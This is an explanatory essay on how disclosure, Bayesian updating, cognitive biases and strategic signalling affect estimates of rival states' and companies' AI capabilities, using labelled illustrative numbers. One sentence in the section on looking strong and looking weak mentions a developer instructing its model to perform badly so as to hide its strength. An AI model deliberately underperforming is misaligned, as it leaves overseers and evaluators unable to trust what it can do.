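# Whether disclosing information corrects or worsens mistaken estimates of rivals' AI capabilities

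## The claim and what would count as correcting an estimate

Governments and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compare themselves with rivals when making many decisions, including how much to spend, how soon to release a new system and how long to test it first. To do this, they must estimate what a rival's systems can do, and because rivals keep much of the evidence private, the estimate can be too high or too low. Analysts often express the comparison as a capability gap, the number of months by which a rival's best AI systems trail one's own, which is negative if the rival leads. Overestimating a rival means believing the gap is smaller than it is, and underestimating a rival means believing it is larger.

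Estimates of rivals' AI capabilities matter because of the competition usually called the AI race. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train ever larger neural networks (programs that learn from data rather than follow hand-written rules), and each generation can do work that the last could not. Many people in industry and government expect this progress to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match or outperform people at most mental tasks, and expect whoever gets there first to gain a large advantage. At a congressional hearing described in AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, predicted that the side with the best models and infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century". Anyone who holds that view has a reason to hurry, and taking precautions would slow them down.

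The word "race" covers several contests. A 2026 working paper from the Hoover Institution describes two, one among perhaps five companies and one between the United States and China. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the two countries alone, including contests to bring AI into the armed forces and the economy. A capability gap stated in months compares the best models on each side, so it measures only the contest to innovate.

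Disclosure here means any event that gives outsiders evidence of an actor's capabilities. A simple argument holds that disclosure improves a government's estimate of a rival whether that estimate is too high or too low, because good evidence lowers an overestimate and raises an underestimate, moving either one towards the truth. The argument is attractive because people can recommend more information without knowing which mistake the government is making.

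Sarah Kreps makes a version of this argument in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She argues that uncertainty about rivals causes more miscalculation than their capabilities do, and that faster progress would be safer if the main players could see each other's advances as they happen.

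### Why estimates of rivals matter

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about how close a rival is to AGI matter more for peace than how close the rival actually is. He writes that a state might attack a rival's data centres or laboratories to stop "real or imagined" progress. Estimates also affect how companies ordinarily behave. Miles Brundage notes in his chapter that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs.

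The best-known race against a rival wrongly believed to be ahead produced the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who pressed the United States to build one feared that Germany would have it first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because his advisers thought it would take three or four years. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail, a remark quoted in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). An overestimate can have large consequences even when it is a reasonable reading of poor evidence. The Bulletin's article says the scientists were right to begin, given how little they knew in 1942.

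A clear example of complacency towards a real rival is harder to find. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news outlet, reports that Americans once assumed they led China by a year or more in the most advanced models, and that the gap has since fallen to two or three months. A government that counts on a year's lead expects to have time to spare for guarding its models against theft or preparing for a rival's next system, while a two-month lead leaves very little. But the old estimate may have been right when people made it, and the gap may have shrunk since. The present figure is also uncertain. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, speaking at the hearing that AEI covered, put China about seven months behind. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* that China also runs models it has not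 released, so the true gap "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest.

Some mistakes about rivals concern their aims rather than their capabilities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing towards AGI, because most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near and its government focuses on spreading existing AI through the economy. If they are right, the United States is wrong to think it is racing China to AGI, however good Chinese models are. Evidence about capabilities would not correct that mistake, and could worsen it if American officials took each strong Chinese model as proof that China is racing.

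### Accuracy, behaviour and safety

Whether information "helps" depends on the goal. It may make an estimate more accurate, may or may not change what the holder of the estimate does, and may raise or lower the chance of a serious accident or a war.

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. Developer A leads developer B by twelve months, and A would like to spend six months testing each new system for dangerous behaviour if it can do so without losing the lead. At first A believes that B is only two months behind, so it tests for one month. Then B's results become public, and A revises its estimate to ten months and extends its testing to six. The error in A's estimate has fallen from ten months to two, and accuracy, behaviour and safety have all improved.

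Suppose A instead makes the opposite mistake. It believes that B trails by twelve months when the true gap is two, and it tests for six months. After the disclosure, A believes that the gap is four months. Its error has again fallen from ten months to two, but A now cuts its testing to three months to stay ahead, so its next system is less safe. The simple argument is attractive because both corrections improve accuracy equally, but they do not have the same effect on safety.

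Correcting an underestimate can sometimes make an actor safer. A government that learns a rival's AI system can break into computer networks, for example, might repair its own. Correcting an overestimate can also intensify a race, because an actor that gave up when it wrongly believed it was hopelessly behind may start competing again once it learns it is only a month behind. An actor already working as fast as it can may learn the exact gap and do nothing differently.

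In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the dilemma in similar terms. Knowledge of capabilities keeps actors from wrongly thinking that they have fallen behind, but actors who learn that they are close to their rivals may cut corners. In their model, which effect is larger depends on how likely a small lead is to win the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), however, had concluded from a simpler model in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge of capabilities raises the danger.

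### Correction, entrenchment and overshoot

Disclosure can correct an estimate, entrench it or make it overshoot. Here *g* is the true gap, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the observer's best guesses before and after the disclosure. Disclosure corrects the estimate if it brings the guess closer to the truth, so that |*m₁* − *g*| is smaller than |*m₀* − *g*|. It entrenches the estimate if the estimate stays wrong while the observer becomes more confident in it. It causes an overshoot if the guess moves past the truth into the opposite error.

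The table gives invented cases in which the true gap is six months and an observer starts by underestimating the rival. The figure after each ± is one standard deviation, which measures the observer's uncertainty.

| Case | Estimate before (months) | Estimate after (months) | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 12 ± 4 | 8 ± 3 | +6 | +2 |
| Entrenchment | 12 ± 4 | 12 ± 1 | +6 | +6 |
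| Overshoot that lands nearer the truth | 12 ± 4 | 3 ± 3 | +6 | −3 |
| Overshoot that lands further away | 12 ± 4 | −2 ± 3 | +6 | −8 |

Entrenchment does damage even though the best guess has not moved. Before the disclosure, the truth was one and a half standard deviations from the guess. An observer with normally distributed uncertainty would have put the probability of an error at least that large at about 13 per cent, enough to justify some insurance against being wrong. Afterwards, the truth is six standard deviations from the guess, and the observer puts the probability of an error at least that large at about two in a billion.

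The third row of the table is both a correction and an overshoot, since an error of three months is smaller than one of six. The overshoot needs its own name because the observer has gone from underestimating the rival to overestimating it, and may go from complacency to alarm.

Under all these definitions, whether an estimate has been corrected depends on where it ends up, whatever the quality of the evidence. If an observer underestimates a rival, the rival's boast may therefore correct the estimate by accident. This could happen in AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports a warning from the engineer Missy Cummings that a state can fake advances fairly easily.

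Some experimental evidence gives reason to expect entrenchment. Richards Heuer's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (CIA, 1999), a chapter on intelligence analysis, questions the assumption that lack of information is the main obstacle to accurate judgement. It draws on a study of expert handicappers, who forecast horse races from data about the horses. According to ASPI, an Australian think tank, the experts were right 15 to 20 per cent of the time when they had only a few facts, and their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. More facts steadily raised their confidence but left their accuracy unchanged. A reader's notes on Heuer's book, *Partial review / thoughts / summaries of “Psychology of Intelligence Analysis”*, give the individual results over 40 races: with more information, three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate, three did not change, and all grew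 more confident. A study of eight handicappers is weak evidence about states, and extra background facts differ from a direct test of a rival's system. The study does show that experts can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Forms of disclosure and who controls them

Evidence about a rival's AI reaches outsiders by several routes, and a different party holds the key to each.

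| Form | Who decides whether it happens | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The developer, which also picks the results and the date | Claims, with selected test scores |
| Release of a model | The developer | Use of the system, and sometimes the system itself |
| Third-party test | The tester; before release, also the developer, which must grant access | Results from someone other than the seller |
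| Inspection | The party under inspection, unless a law or treaty obliges it | A view of sites, hardware or records |
| Leak | An employee, a thief or a spy | Whatever that person could take |

Developers can influence even independent testing of their AI. Britain and the United States have set up government institutes to examine advanced AI, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that companies may withhold information from them if no law compels its release. The institutes may also not know what to ask for. When they share results with each other, each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

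A developer gives up the most control when it releases an open-weight model, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run and test it. At least seven Chinese developers now release capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American security. The developer cannot choose what outsiders will find in such a model, but it chooses which model to publish and can keep a better one unreleased.

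Observing a rival without entering its sites is a weaker substitute for inspection. Kreps mentions data centres' energy use and the tracking of computing power. These indicate how hard a rival is trying, but an analyst must still infer from that effort what its systems can do.

### Disclosing capabilities and disclosing methods

The simple argument concerns information about how capable a system is, such as its score on a programming test. Information about how its developer built it, such as the training data, code and trained parameters, is different because a rival that obtains it can use it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* makes this point about model parameters, which would let a competing state catch up more quickly. The capability gap then changes along with the estimate of it, and anyone who later compares the two has to work out which one changed.

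In practice the two kinds of information overlap. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) repeats a remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible. When a rival succeeds, other laboratories learn that the problem has a solution, and so where to put their effort. Testing a model for dangerous abilities often requires special techniques to draw them out, and publishing those techniques may help someone misuse the model. Even ordinary commercial release gives rivals material to copy. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and favours tighter controls on them, says that they have kept close partly through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

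Some proposals limit what developers disclose or who sees it. Kreps proposes that rivals see evaluation results and rough indicators of scale while architectures and training data stay private. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests that developers could report only when a model passes a dangerous threshold, set high enough to hide the detail. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes sending pre-release findings to government institutes, partly because publishing them could lead competitors to behave less responsibly. But a rival that never sees the findings cannot use them to correct its estimate, and it learns little about the size of the gap from a single threshold.

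### What the different kinds of evidence can contribute

Belief-updating theory describes how an observer should combine new evidence with an existing view, so it can show when evidence should bring an estimate closer to the truth. It takes the evidence as given, so models of strategic disclosure are needed to analyze what rivals would choose to reveal. Race models start from what each side knows and derive how much risk it will take. Their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about the contest.

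Controlled experiments provide the strongest evidence on behaviour because researchers can inform some participants and not others, but the participants seldom have as much at stake as a government does. In military history the stakes were real, and historians can sometimes compare an old estimate with the rival's own records. However, there are few cases, and spectacular mistakes attract more study than sound estimates. The releases and evaluations of 2025 and 2026 concern AI rivals themselves, but the true capability gap is still disputed, so researchers can more easily show that observers changed their minds than that their estimates became more accurate.

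## How a mistaken estimate changes when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule is the standard account in probability theory of how to revise a belief. An observer starts with a probability for each possible value of the capability gap and asks how likely the new evidence would be if that value were true. The observer multiplies the two probabilities for each value, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. Values that made the evidence relatively likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

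The arithmetic is simple when the prior follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the signal equals the true gap plus normally distributed noise. Let *m₀* be the observer's best guess and *u* its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Let *v* be the variance of the noise. After a signal *s*, the new best guess is a weighted average of the old guess and the signal:

*m₁* = (1 − *w*)*m₀* + *ws*, where *w* = *u*/(*u* + *v*)

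The weight *w* lies between zero and one, and it is larger when the observer was less certain or the signal is more precise. The posterior variance is (1 − *w*)*u*, so the signal always makes the observer more certain.

Suppose two analysts in one country, A and B, watch the same rival, whose best systems trail their country's by six months. A believes the gap is twelve months and so underestimates the rival, while B believes it is zero and so overestimates it. Each estimate has a standard deviation of four months, and the signal, perhaps a third-party test, has one of three months. The weight on the signal is then 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64. These figures, like all the arithmetic about analysts in this section, are illustrative and do not come from a published source.

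Suppose the signal is exactly six months. A's estimate moves to 0.36 × 12 + 0.64 × 6, or about 8.2 months, and B's moves to 0.64 × 6, or about 3.8. Both errors shrink from six months to 2.2, as the simple argument predicts, and both standard deviations fall from 4 months to 2.4. After ten such signals, their estimates would differ by 0.6 of a month.

### When evidence helps on average

Few signals land exactly on the truth. Let *b* be the error in the prior guess, *m₀* − *g*, and let *e* be the noise in the signal. The error afterwards is then (1 − *w*)*b* + *we*. Since the noise averages zero, the average squared error afterwards is (1 − *w*)²*b*² + *w*²*v*. For evidence to help on average, this must be smaller than *b*². Collecting the terms in *b* gives *w*²*v* < *w*(2 − *w*)*b*², and dividing by *w*(2 − *w*) gives the condition:

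*b*² > *wv*/(2 − *w*)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.64 × 9/1.36, or 4.2, which corresponds to an error of about 2.1 months. A and B are both off by six months, well above that. Their average squared error falls from 36 to 8.4, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.9 months.

A third analyst, C, believes the gap is seven months, so she is off by only one month. If she is as uncertain as the others, she gives the signal the same weight, and her typical error rises from one month to almost two. About three times in five, the signal moves her estimate further from the truth.

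The signal can also mislead A. A reading above twelve months, which has about a 2 per cent chance of occurring, would push her estimate further from the truth. A reading below 2.6 months, which has about a 13 per cent chance, would make her overshoot, although her new estimate would usually still be closer to the truth than her first.

C has no reason to ignore the signal, because she cannot know that her estimate is nearly right. She expects to be off by about four months, and a signal of this quality would cut that to 2.4. If the errors of analysts like her do have a standard deviation of about four months, the signal improves their estimates on average, because it helps those who are badly mistaken more than it hurts those who are nearly right. That condition matters more to someone deciding whether to publish a noisy measurement, because publication can worsen the audience's estimates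 if they are already much more accurate than the audience realises.

Evidence is more likely to worsen an estimate when observers underestimate the noise in it. If the noise has a standard deviation of six months but everyone assumes three, they still give the evidence a weight of 0.64, but it helps only when their initial error exceeds 4.1 months, rather than 2.1.

### When observers take a biased signal for an honest one

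Noise scatters signals on both sides of the truth, while bias shifts them to one side. Suppose the rival exaggerates by five months, so the signal reads one. A and B mistake it for an honest signal with the usual noise.

| What the analysts see | A's estimate (months) | A's error | B's estimate (months) | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12 ± 4 | +6 | 0 ± 4 | −6 |
| An honest signal of 6 | 8.2 ± 2.4 | +2.2 | 3.8 ± 2.4 | −2.2 |
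| An exaggerated signal of 1 | 5.0 ± 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 ± 2.4 | −5.4 |
| A signal of 1, then an honest 6 | 5.4 ± 1.9 | −0.6 | 2.7 ± 1.9 | −3.3 |

The exaggeration happens to bring A's estimate closer to the truth than an honest test would have. She now slightly overestimates the rival, and if she kept hearing the same exaggeration, her estimate would drift towards one month.

The exaggeration entrenches B's mistake. His guess rises from 0 to 0.64, which strictly counts as a correction because it is nearer the truth, but his uncertainty shrinks much faster than his error. As a result, his guess is now 2.2 standard deviations from the truth, up from 1.5 before any evidence arrived. An honest signal would have cut that distance to 0.9. The probability he gives to a gap of six months or more falls from about 7 per cent to about 1 per cent.

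Because B is more certain, he gives the next signal a weight of only 0.39. An honest reading of six moves his estimate to 2.7 months, rather than the 3.8 it would have reached without the boast. The truth is now 1.7 standard deviations from his estimate, more than before he saw any evidence. After the boast, he needs seven honest readings of six, rather than three, to come within a month of the truth.

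The formula makes this worse because the posterior variance does not depend on the signal's value. If the rival had claimed to be twenty months ahead, B would have believed much of the claim and become just as certain. A real analyst would suspect such a claim, and a model must include doubt about the source to reflect that.

### Misreading evidence that contradicts a belief

An observer can also go wrong by misreading good evidence. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag model this tendency, known as confirmation bias, in *First Impressions Matter* (1999). Their observer wants to know which of two things is true, such as whether a rival is close behind or far behind. Signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the right answer with a probability *θ* greater than one half. The observer correctly reads any signal that agrees with the answer they currently favour. When a signal disagrees, there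 is a probability *q* that they misread it as agreeing. They are unaware of this, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the signals as they perceive them.

Suppose the observer currently favours the wrong answer. Each signal points to the truth with probability *θ*, and the observer reads such a signal correctly with probability 1 − *q*, so the observer perceives evidence for the truth with probability *θ*(1 − *q*). If this is below one half, most of what the observer perceives supports the mistake, and more evidence tends to strengthen it. With signals that are right 70 per cent of the time, this happens when *q* exceeds about 0.29.

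With *θ* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.4, such an observer has about a 13 per cent chance of becoming permanently convinced of the wrong answer if they start undecided. The chance rises to 37 per cent if they start 70 per cent sure of the wrong answer, and to 54 per cent if they start 84 per cent sure. If these observers read every signal correctly, all of them would eventually learn the truth.

The order of the evidence can also matter. In the normal example, A and B would reach the same estimates even if the honest signal came before the boast. But in Rabin and Schrag's model, early signals affect how the observer reads later ones, so a misleading report does more damage if it comes first.

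The model keeps *q* constant, although people are presumably more likely to misread an ambiguous signal than a clear one. The energy use of a rival's data centres, one of the indicators Kreps proposed watching, could fit either belief about the rival's systems. An AI model that outsiders can run themselves is harder to misread.

### Counting one source several times

An observer often receives the same finding through several channels and may count each as separate evidence. Suppose a single honest test reads two months, and A sees the result in four news reports. If she recognises the common source, her estimate moves from 12 to 5.6 months, with a standard deviation of 2.4, which is very close to the truth. If she treats the reports as four independent tests, her estimate moves to 3.2 months, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so she overshoots by 2.8 months and is much too confident.

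*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people make this mistake when they know exactly how the reports arise. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. Another saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each of that estimate and one other computer's. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could recover each missing estimate by doubling the average and subtracting the first estimate.

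In one task the true number was 10, and the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0. The second group therefore saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The best estimate from this evidence was 7.75, the average of the original four numbers, but averaging the four numbers the second group saw gave 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups differed significantly in the direction that double counting would produce. People in the second group tended either to correct for the overlap almost fully or to ignore it almost fully.

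Tripling the payments made participants work longer but did not reduce double counting, while simplifying the task did. Enke and Zimmermann score double counting from 0 for none to 1 for complete neglect of the overlap. The median participant scored 0.68 in the main experiment and 0 when there were only two computers and one average. Other versions of the harder task gave 0.24 and 0.39, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Professional analysts are more practised than students at tracing reports to their origins, but they seldom have a diagram showing which reports share a source.

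Double counting an unbiased shared source makes people's beliefs move too far in response to whatever it reports, but their estimates are still right on average. Double counting can even improve an estimate by luck. In the container task, 9.88 was closer to the true number than the best estimate was, and A would also have gained from double counting if the test had read exactly six.

### When opinions merge

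These errors may be temporary, since more evidence should eventually outweigh any starting point. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to that effect in 1962. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes the result in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, writing that "rational (and not too opinionated)" people will agree once they have enough data in common.

The exact version, set out in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, compares the probabilities *P* and *Q* that two observers give to an entire endless stream of data. The theorem requires that *Q* give zero probability to every event to which *P* gives zero probability, a condition called absolute continuity. The observer who holds *Q* can then be certain that the two observers' forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks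 to zero as both see more data. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both observers can be certain of this.

Absolute continuity fails when one observer rules out something that the other thinks possible. If B gave zero probability to any gap over three months, no evidence could raise his estimate above three months, while A continued to believe the gap was six. An observer can learn something he initially thought unlikely, as long as he gave it some probability.

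The observers must also see the same data and apply Bayes' rule to it. An analyst with secret intelligence has different data from one who relies on public tests, and people who misread signals in the way Rabin and Schrag describe do not apply the rule to the data they were shown.

The theorem puts no limit on how much data A and B may need to reach agreement. The capability gap may also change while the evidence comes in. Suppose it drifts at random, with a standard deviation of two months between signals. A and B will still come to agree, because the evidence eventually outweighs their old opinions. But with signals of the same quality as before, neither can ever estimate the current gap with a standard deviation below about 2.1 months.

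The most important limit is that the forecasts concern future data, while governments care about the facts behind the data. Suppose the rival always exaggerates by five months and A and B always believe it. Their estimates will both converge on one month. They will agree with each other and correctly expect the next report to read about one month, but both will be wrong about the gap by five months. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) stress in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that two people can agree completely about which signals will appear and still disagree about the fact that produced them.

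### Disagreeing about what a signal means

Suppose A and B are less trusting and think the source may shift its reports in either direction, by an amount with a standard deviation of four months. A reading of one month then moves B only to 0.4 months and leaves his standard deviation at 3.1, so a boast entrenches him less. But this caution makes both analysts less accurate if the source is honest. Even after endless honest reports averaging six months, they can tell only that the gap and the shift add up to six. A settles at nine months and B at three, each with a standard deviation of 2.8, so half of their original disagreement remains.

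In this example the remaining disagreement fades as doubt about the source shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this does not always happen. In any model where observers are certain what signals mean, adding an arbitrarily small amount of doubt, of a suitable kind, can leave both observers almost certain that they will never agree.

Their proof uses a simple case, shown here with illustrative numbers. A and B now want to know only whether the rival is close. A puts the probability at one third and B at two thirds. They watch a long series of tests. A expects a close rival to do well in 75 per cent of the tests and a distant one in 25 per cent, give or take a percentage point. B expects 80 and 20 per cent. Each also allows a 1 per cent chance that the results are unrelated to how close the rival is.

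In the long run, the rival does well in 80 per cent of the tests. B becomes almost certain that it is close. A had thought such a result nearly impossible whether the rival was close or far, so she concludes that the tests are uninformative and still puts the chance that it is close at one third. If the figure had been 75 per cent, A would have become almost certain that the rival was close, and B would have stayed at two thirds. Before the tests began, each could be about 99 per cent sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other would not.

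If observers' beliefs about how signals behave have thin tails, as in a normal distribution, their disagreement vanishes as their doubt about the signals does. With thicker tails, which give more probability to extreme cases, disagreement can persist. Acemoglu and colleagues note that thick tails arise naturally when people are unsure how reliable their own model is, as is common when judging a secretive rival. They also show that observers can agree closely for a long time before ending up far apart, because the differences between their models matter only once they have enough data to draw fine distinctions. Governments never have endless data, so the period of agreement may matter more to them than the eventual disagreement.

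People with such doubts may also trust evidence less when it is stronger. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who search a country for radioactive residue. Residue at one site would be strong evidence of a secret nuclear weapons programme, and residue at three would look conclusive. But if the inspectors found it everywhere, they would suspect their instruments.

Observers' estimates can move apart even when they agree on exactly how the evidence arises. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two people who apply Bayes' rule to the same evidence should move in opposite directions on a yes-or-no question. If the evidence depends only on the answer, and they agree on how, they must move in the same direction. If the evidence also depends on something else, about which they have different beliefs, one may become more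 confident in an answer while the other becomes less so.

This could easily happen with AI, because a rival need not publish its best model. Suppose a rival releases a model of middling quality, and A and B agree on how likely that was in each of four situations:

| | The rival publishes its best model | The rival holds its best model back |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is close | 10% | 80% |
| The rival is far behind | 60% | 30% |

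A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is close and a 90 per cent chance that it publishes its best model. B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival is close and only a 20 per cent chance that it publishes its best. The rival then releases a middling model. A thinks this is probably the best the rival can do, and her probability that it is close falls to 11 per cent. B takes the release as a sign that the rival is hiding a stronger model, and his probability rises to 81 per cent. The same release has strengthened both opinions, so one of them must have moved further from the truth.

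Jern and colleagues randomly generated 20,000 sets of probabilities for each of several arrangements that allow divergence, and two simulated observers moved apart in between 4.8 and 11.7 per cent of them. These figures do not measure how often real observers diverge. Jern and colleagues also have a result that bears on the argument that evidence corrects mistakes on both sides. They show that, on a yes-or-no question, every arrangement that allows two people to move towards each other from opposite sides also allows them to move apart under a different set of probabilities.

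Jern and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way, using 417 participants recruited online. Each participant saw a chart of how common four invented diseases were, judged which of two classes of disease a patient had, and then saw two contradictory test results. For some participants, one test pointed to the most common disease in the class they already favoured and the other to a very rare disease, so it made sense to dismiss the second and become more confident in their first judgement. When reminded that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43 per cent of this group became more confident, against 22 per cent in a comparison group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. The researchers call this "qualified support" for their account.

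The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out a limit to such explanations in *Rational Polarization*. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal their estimate of what they will rationally think later, so they cannot expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average. In the example, A gives a 45 per cent chance to a middling release, which would lower her estimate to 11 per cent, and a 55 per cent chance to some other release, which would raise it to 45 per cent. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average about 30 per cent, which is where she started. Dorst argues that predictable polarisation may still be rational, but only without the standard assumptions. An intelligence agency can apply the same test to itself. If its analysts can tell before a rival's next release that they will be more alarmed afterwards, whatever it contains,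 they are not following Bayes' rule.

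## What rivals choose to reveal and whether they are believed

Most evidence about a rival's AI is published by the rival itself, which usually wants outsiders to reach a particular conclusion. An observer who knows this can learn from what the rival leaves out. Around 1980, economists worked out the extreme case, in which a seller who knows more about a product than its customers do cannot hide anything from them.

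Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Customers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or may say that the box holds "at least" some number, but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, customers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Paul Milgrom published a version of the same argument that year, and economists call the process unravelling.

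Suppose an AI developer trails the leader by 2, 8 or 11 months, and observers think each equally likely. (The numbers here and in the examples below are invented.) The developer wants to look as close to the leader as possible, and it can publish proof of its position or publish nothing. If developers always kept quiet, observers would guess the average, 7 months. A developer only 2 months behind looks better if it publishes, so it does. Observers then know that a silent developer must be 8 or 11 months behind, and they guess 9.5. A developer 8 months behind now looks better if it publishes, so it does too. Only a developer 11 months behind has nothing to gain from publishing, so observers correctly take silence to mean 11 months.

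Before any disclosure, observers would have underestimated the strongest developer by five months and overestimated the weakest by four. Unravelling removes both errors, so it is the case that best supports the argument that information corrects both underestimates and overestimates.

### When silence stops being informative

The argument holds only if the developer can prove its position, publishing has no downside for it, and observers know that it has the proof and are suspicious when they do not see it. The table shows what happens to the three developers when some of these conditions fail.

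| Conditions | Who publishes | Observers' estimate after silence | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | Developers 2 and 8 months behind | 11 months | None |
| Publishing costs as much as looking 4 months weaker | Only the developer 2 months behind | 9.5 months | Underestimate of 1.5 months at 8, overestimate of 1.5 at 11 |
| Only a third of developers have proof | Only a developer 2 months behind that has proof | 7.6 months | Underestimate of 5.6 months at 2 (without proof), overestimates of 0.4 at 8 and 3.4 at 11 |
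| Nobody can check any claim | Anyone, but observers ignore it | 7 months | Underestimate of 5 months at 2, overestimates of 1 at 8 and 4 at 11 |

If publishing would lose it four months, the developer eight months behind keeps quiet, because it would gain at most three. Such losses are common in AI, because a convincing account of a system can help competitors copy it. Disclosure also carries legal risk. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what would protect a developer that disclosed a danger before it had a remedy. They thought that without legal protection, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

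The third row covers observers who do not know whether a developer has anything to reveal. In this example, there are three developers at each distance, nine in all, and one of each three has proof of its distance. The developer with proof that it is 2 months behind publishes. The other eight stay silent, and observers estimate their distance at the group's average, 7.6 months. A developer 8 months behind would rather accept that estimate than publish, even if it has proof. Observers learn very little from silence in this case, because most of the silent developers had no proof to publish.

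AI companies often use models internally before they sell them, and outsiders may not know that a new model exists. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competition between AI firms, assumes that rivals see a firm's capabilities only after a deployment lag. During the lag, a firm that discloses nothing may have made no progress or a great deal.

Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. If sellers could make only untestable claims, good and bad sellers would say the same things and customers would pay them the same price. A score that outsiders can reproduce by running a released model is like the diamond's weight, while a developer's statement that its unreleased model is the strongest in the world is like the doctor's claim.

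A true but selective claim falls between the two. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman with a chart showing a low lifetime cost for one furnace. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman picked it. AI developers likewise choose which test scores to announce. An observer who knows the standard tests can treat a missing score as a bad sign, but there are now so many tests that a missing score may mean only that nobody ran that one. Observers also need to be as suspicious as Grossman's customers, and people in laboratory tests of unravelling have often judged silence too favourably.

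### Looking strong and looking weak

In Grossman's market everyone knows that the seller wants to look good. But an AI developer or its government may want to look strong to investors and to rivals that might attack, or weak so that rivals do not speed up, tighten export controls or sabotage its data centres. Karl Mueller's advice on preventing attacks on AI projects, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reflects both motives. He suggests that a state can hide and harden its facilities so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed, or reassure the rival through transparency.

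If observers were sure that a developer wanted to look weak, unravelling would run the other way and silence would suggest strength. But solving a hard problem in public proves only that a developer's AI is at least that good. No demonstration can prove that the developer has nothing better, since it may have held back a stronger model or told the model to perform badly. Demonstrations are therefore much better at correcting underestimates than overestimates, because correcting an overestimate requires evidence about everything the developer has. This difference is a serious problem for the simple argument, which treats the two mistakes as symmetric.

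Political scientists have studied the same difficulty in disputes between states. War is costly, so two states that agreed about who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that they sometimes fail partly because each state has private information about its strength and resolve, and incentives to misrepresent it.

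An example shows how the incentives block communication. A state and its rival dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. The rival has either a 70 or a 40 per cent chance of winning, and only the rival knows which. A strong rival expects 60 from war (70 minus the cost of 10), so it rejects any smaller share. A weak rival expects 30. The state thinks a strong and a weak rival equally likely. If it offers 60, there is peace and it keeps 40. If it offers 30, a weak rival accepts and leaves it 70, but a strong rival fights and leaves it with an expected 20. The average is 45, which is more than 40, so the state offers 30, and there is war whenever the rival is strong.

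The rival cannot fix this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak rival would make the same announcement to get 60 instead of 30. Proof would fix it, because the other state would then offer 60 to a rival it knew to be strong and 30 to one it knew to be weak, and neither rival would fight. In this example, a more accurate estimate makes the outcome safer, provided that the other state has a reason to believe the evidence.

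AI makes it easier for states to disagree about who would win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI systems the way they can count planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could study the same evidence and each conclude that it had the advantage. One of them might also have lost its advantage without knowing, if the other had secretly broken into its networks.

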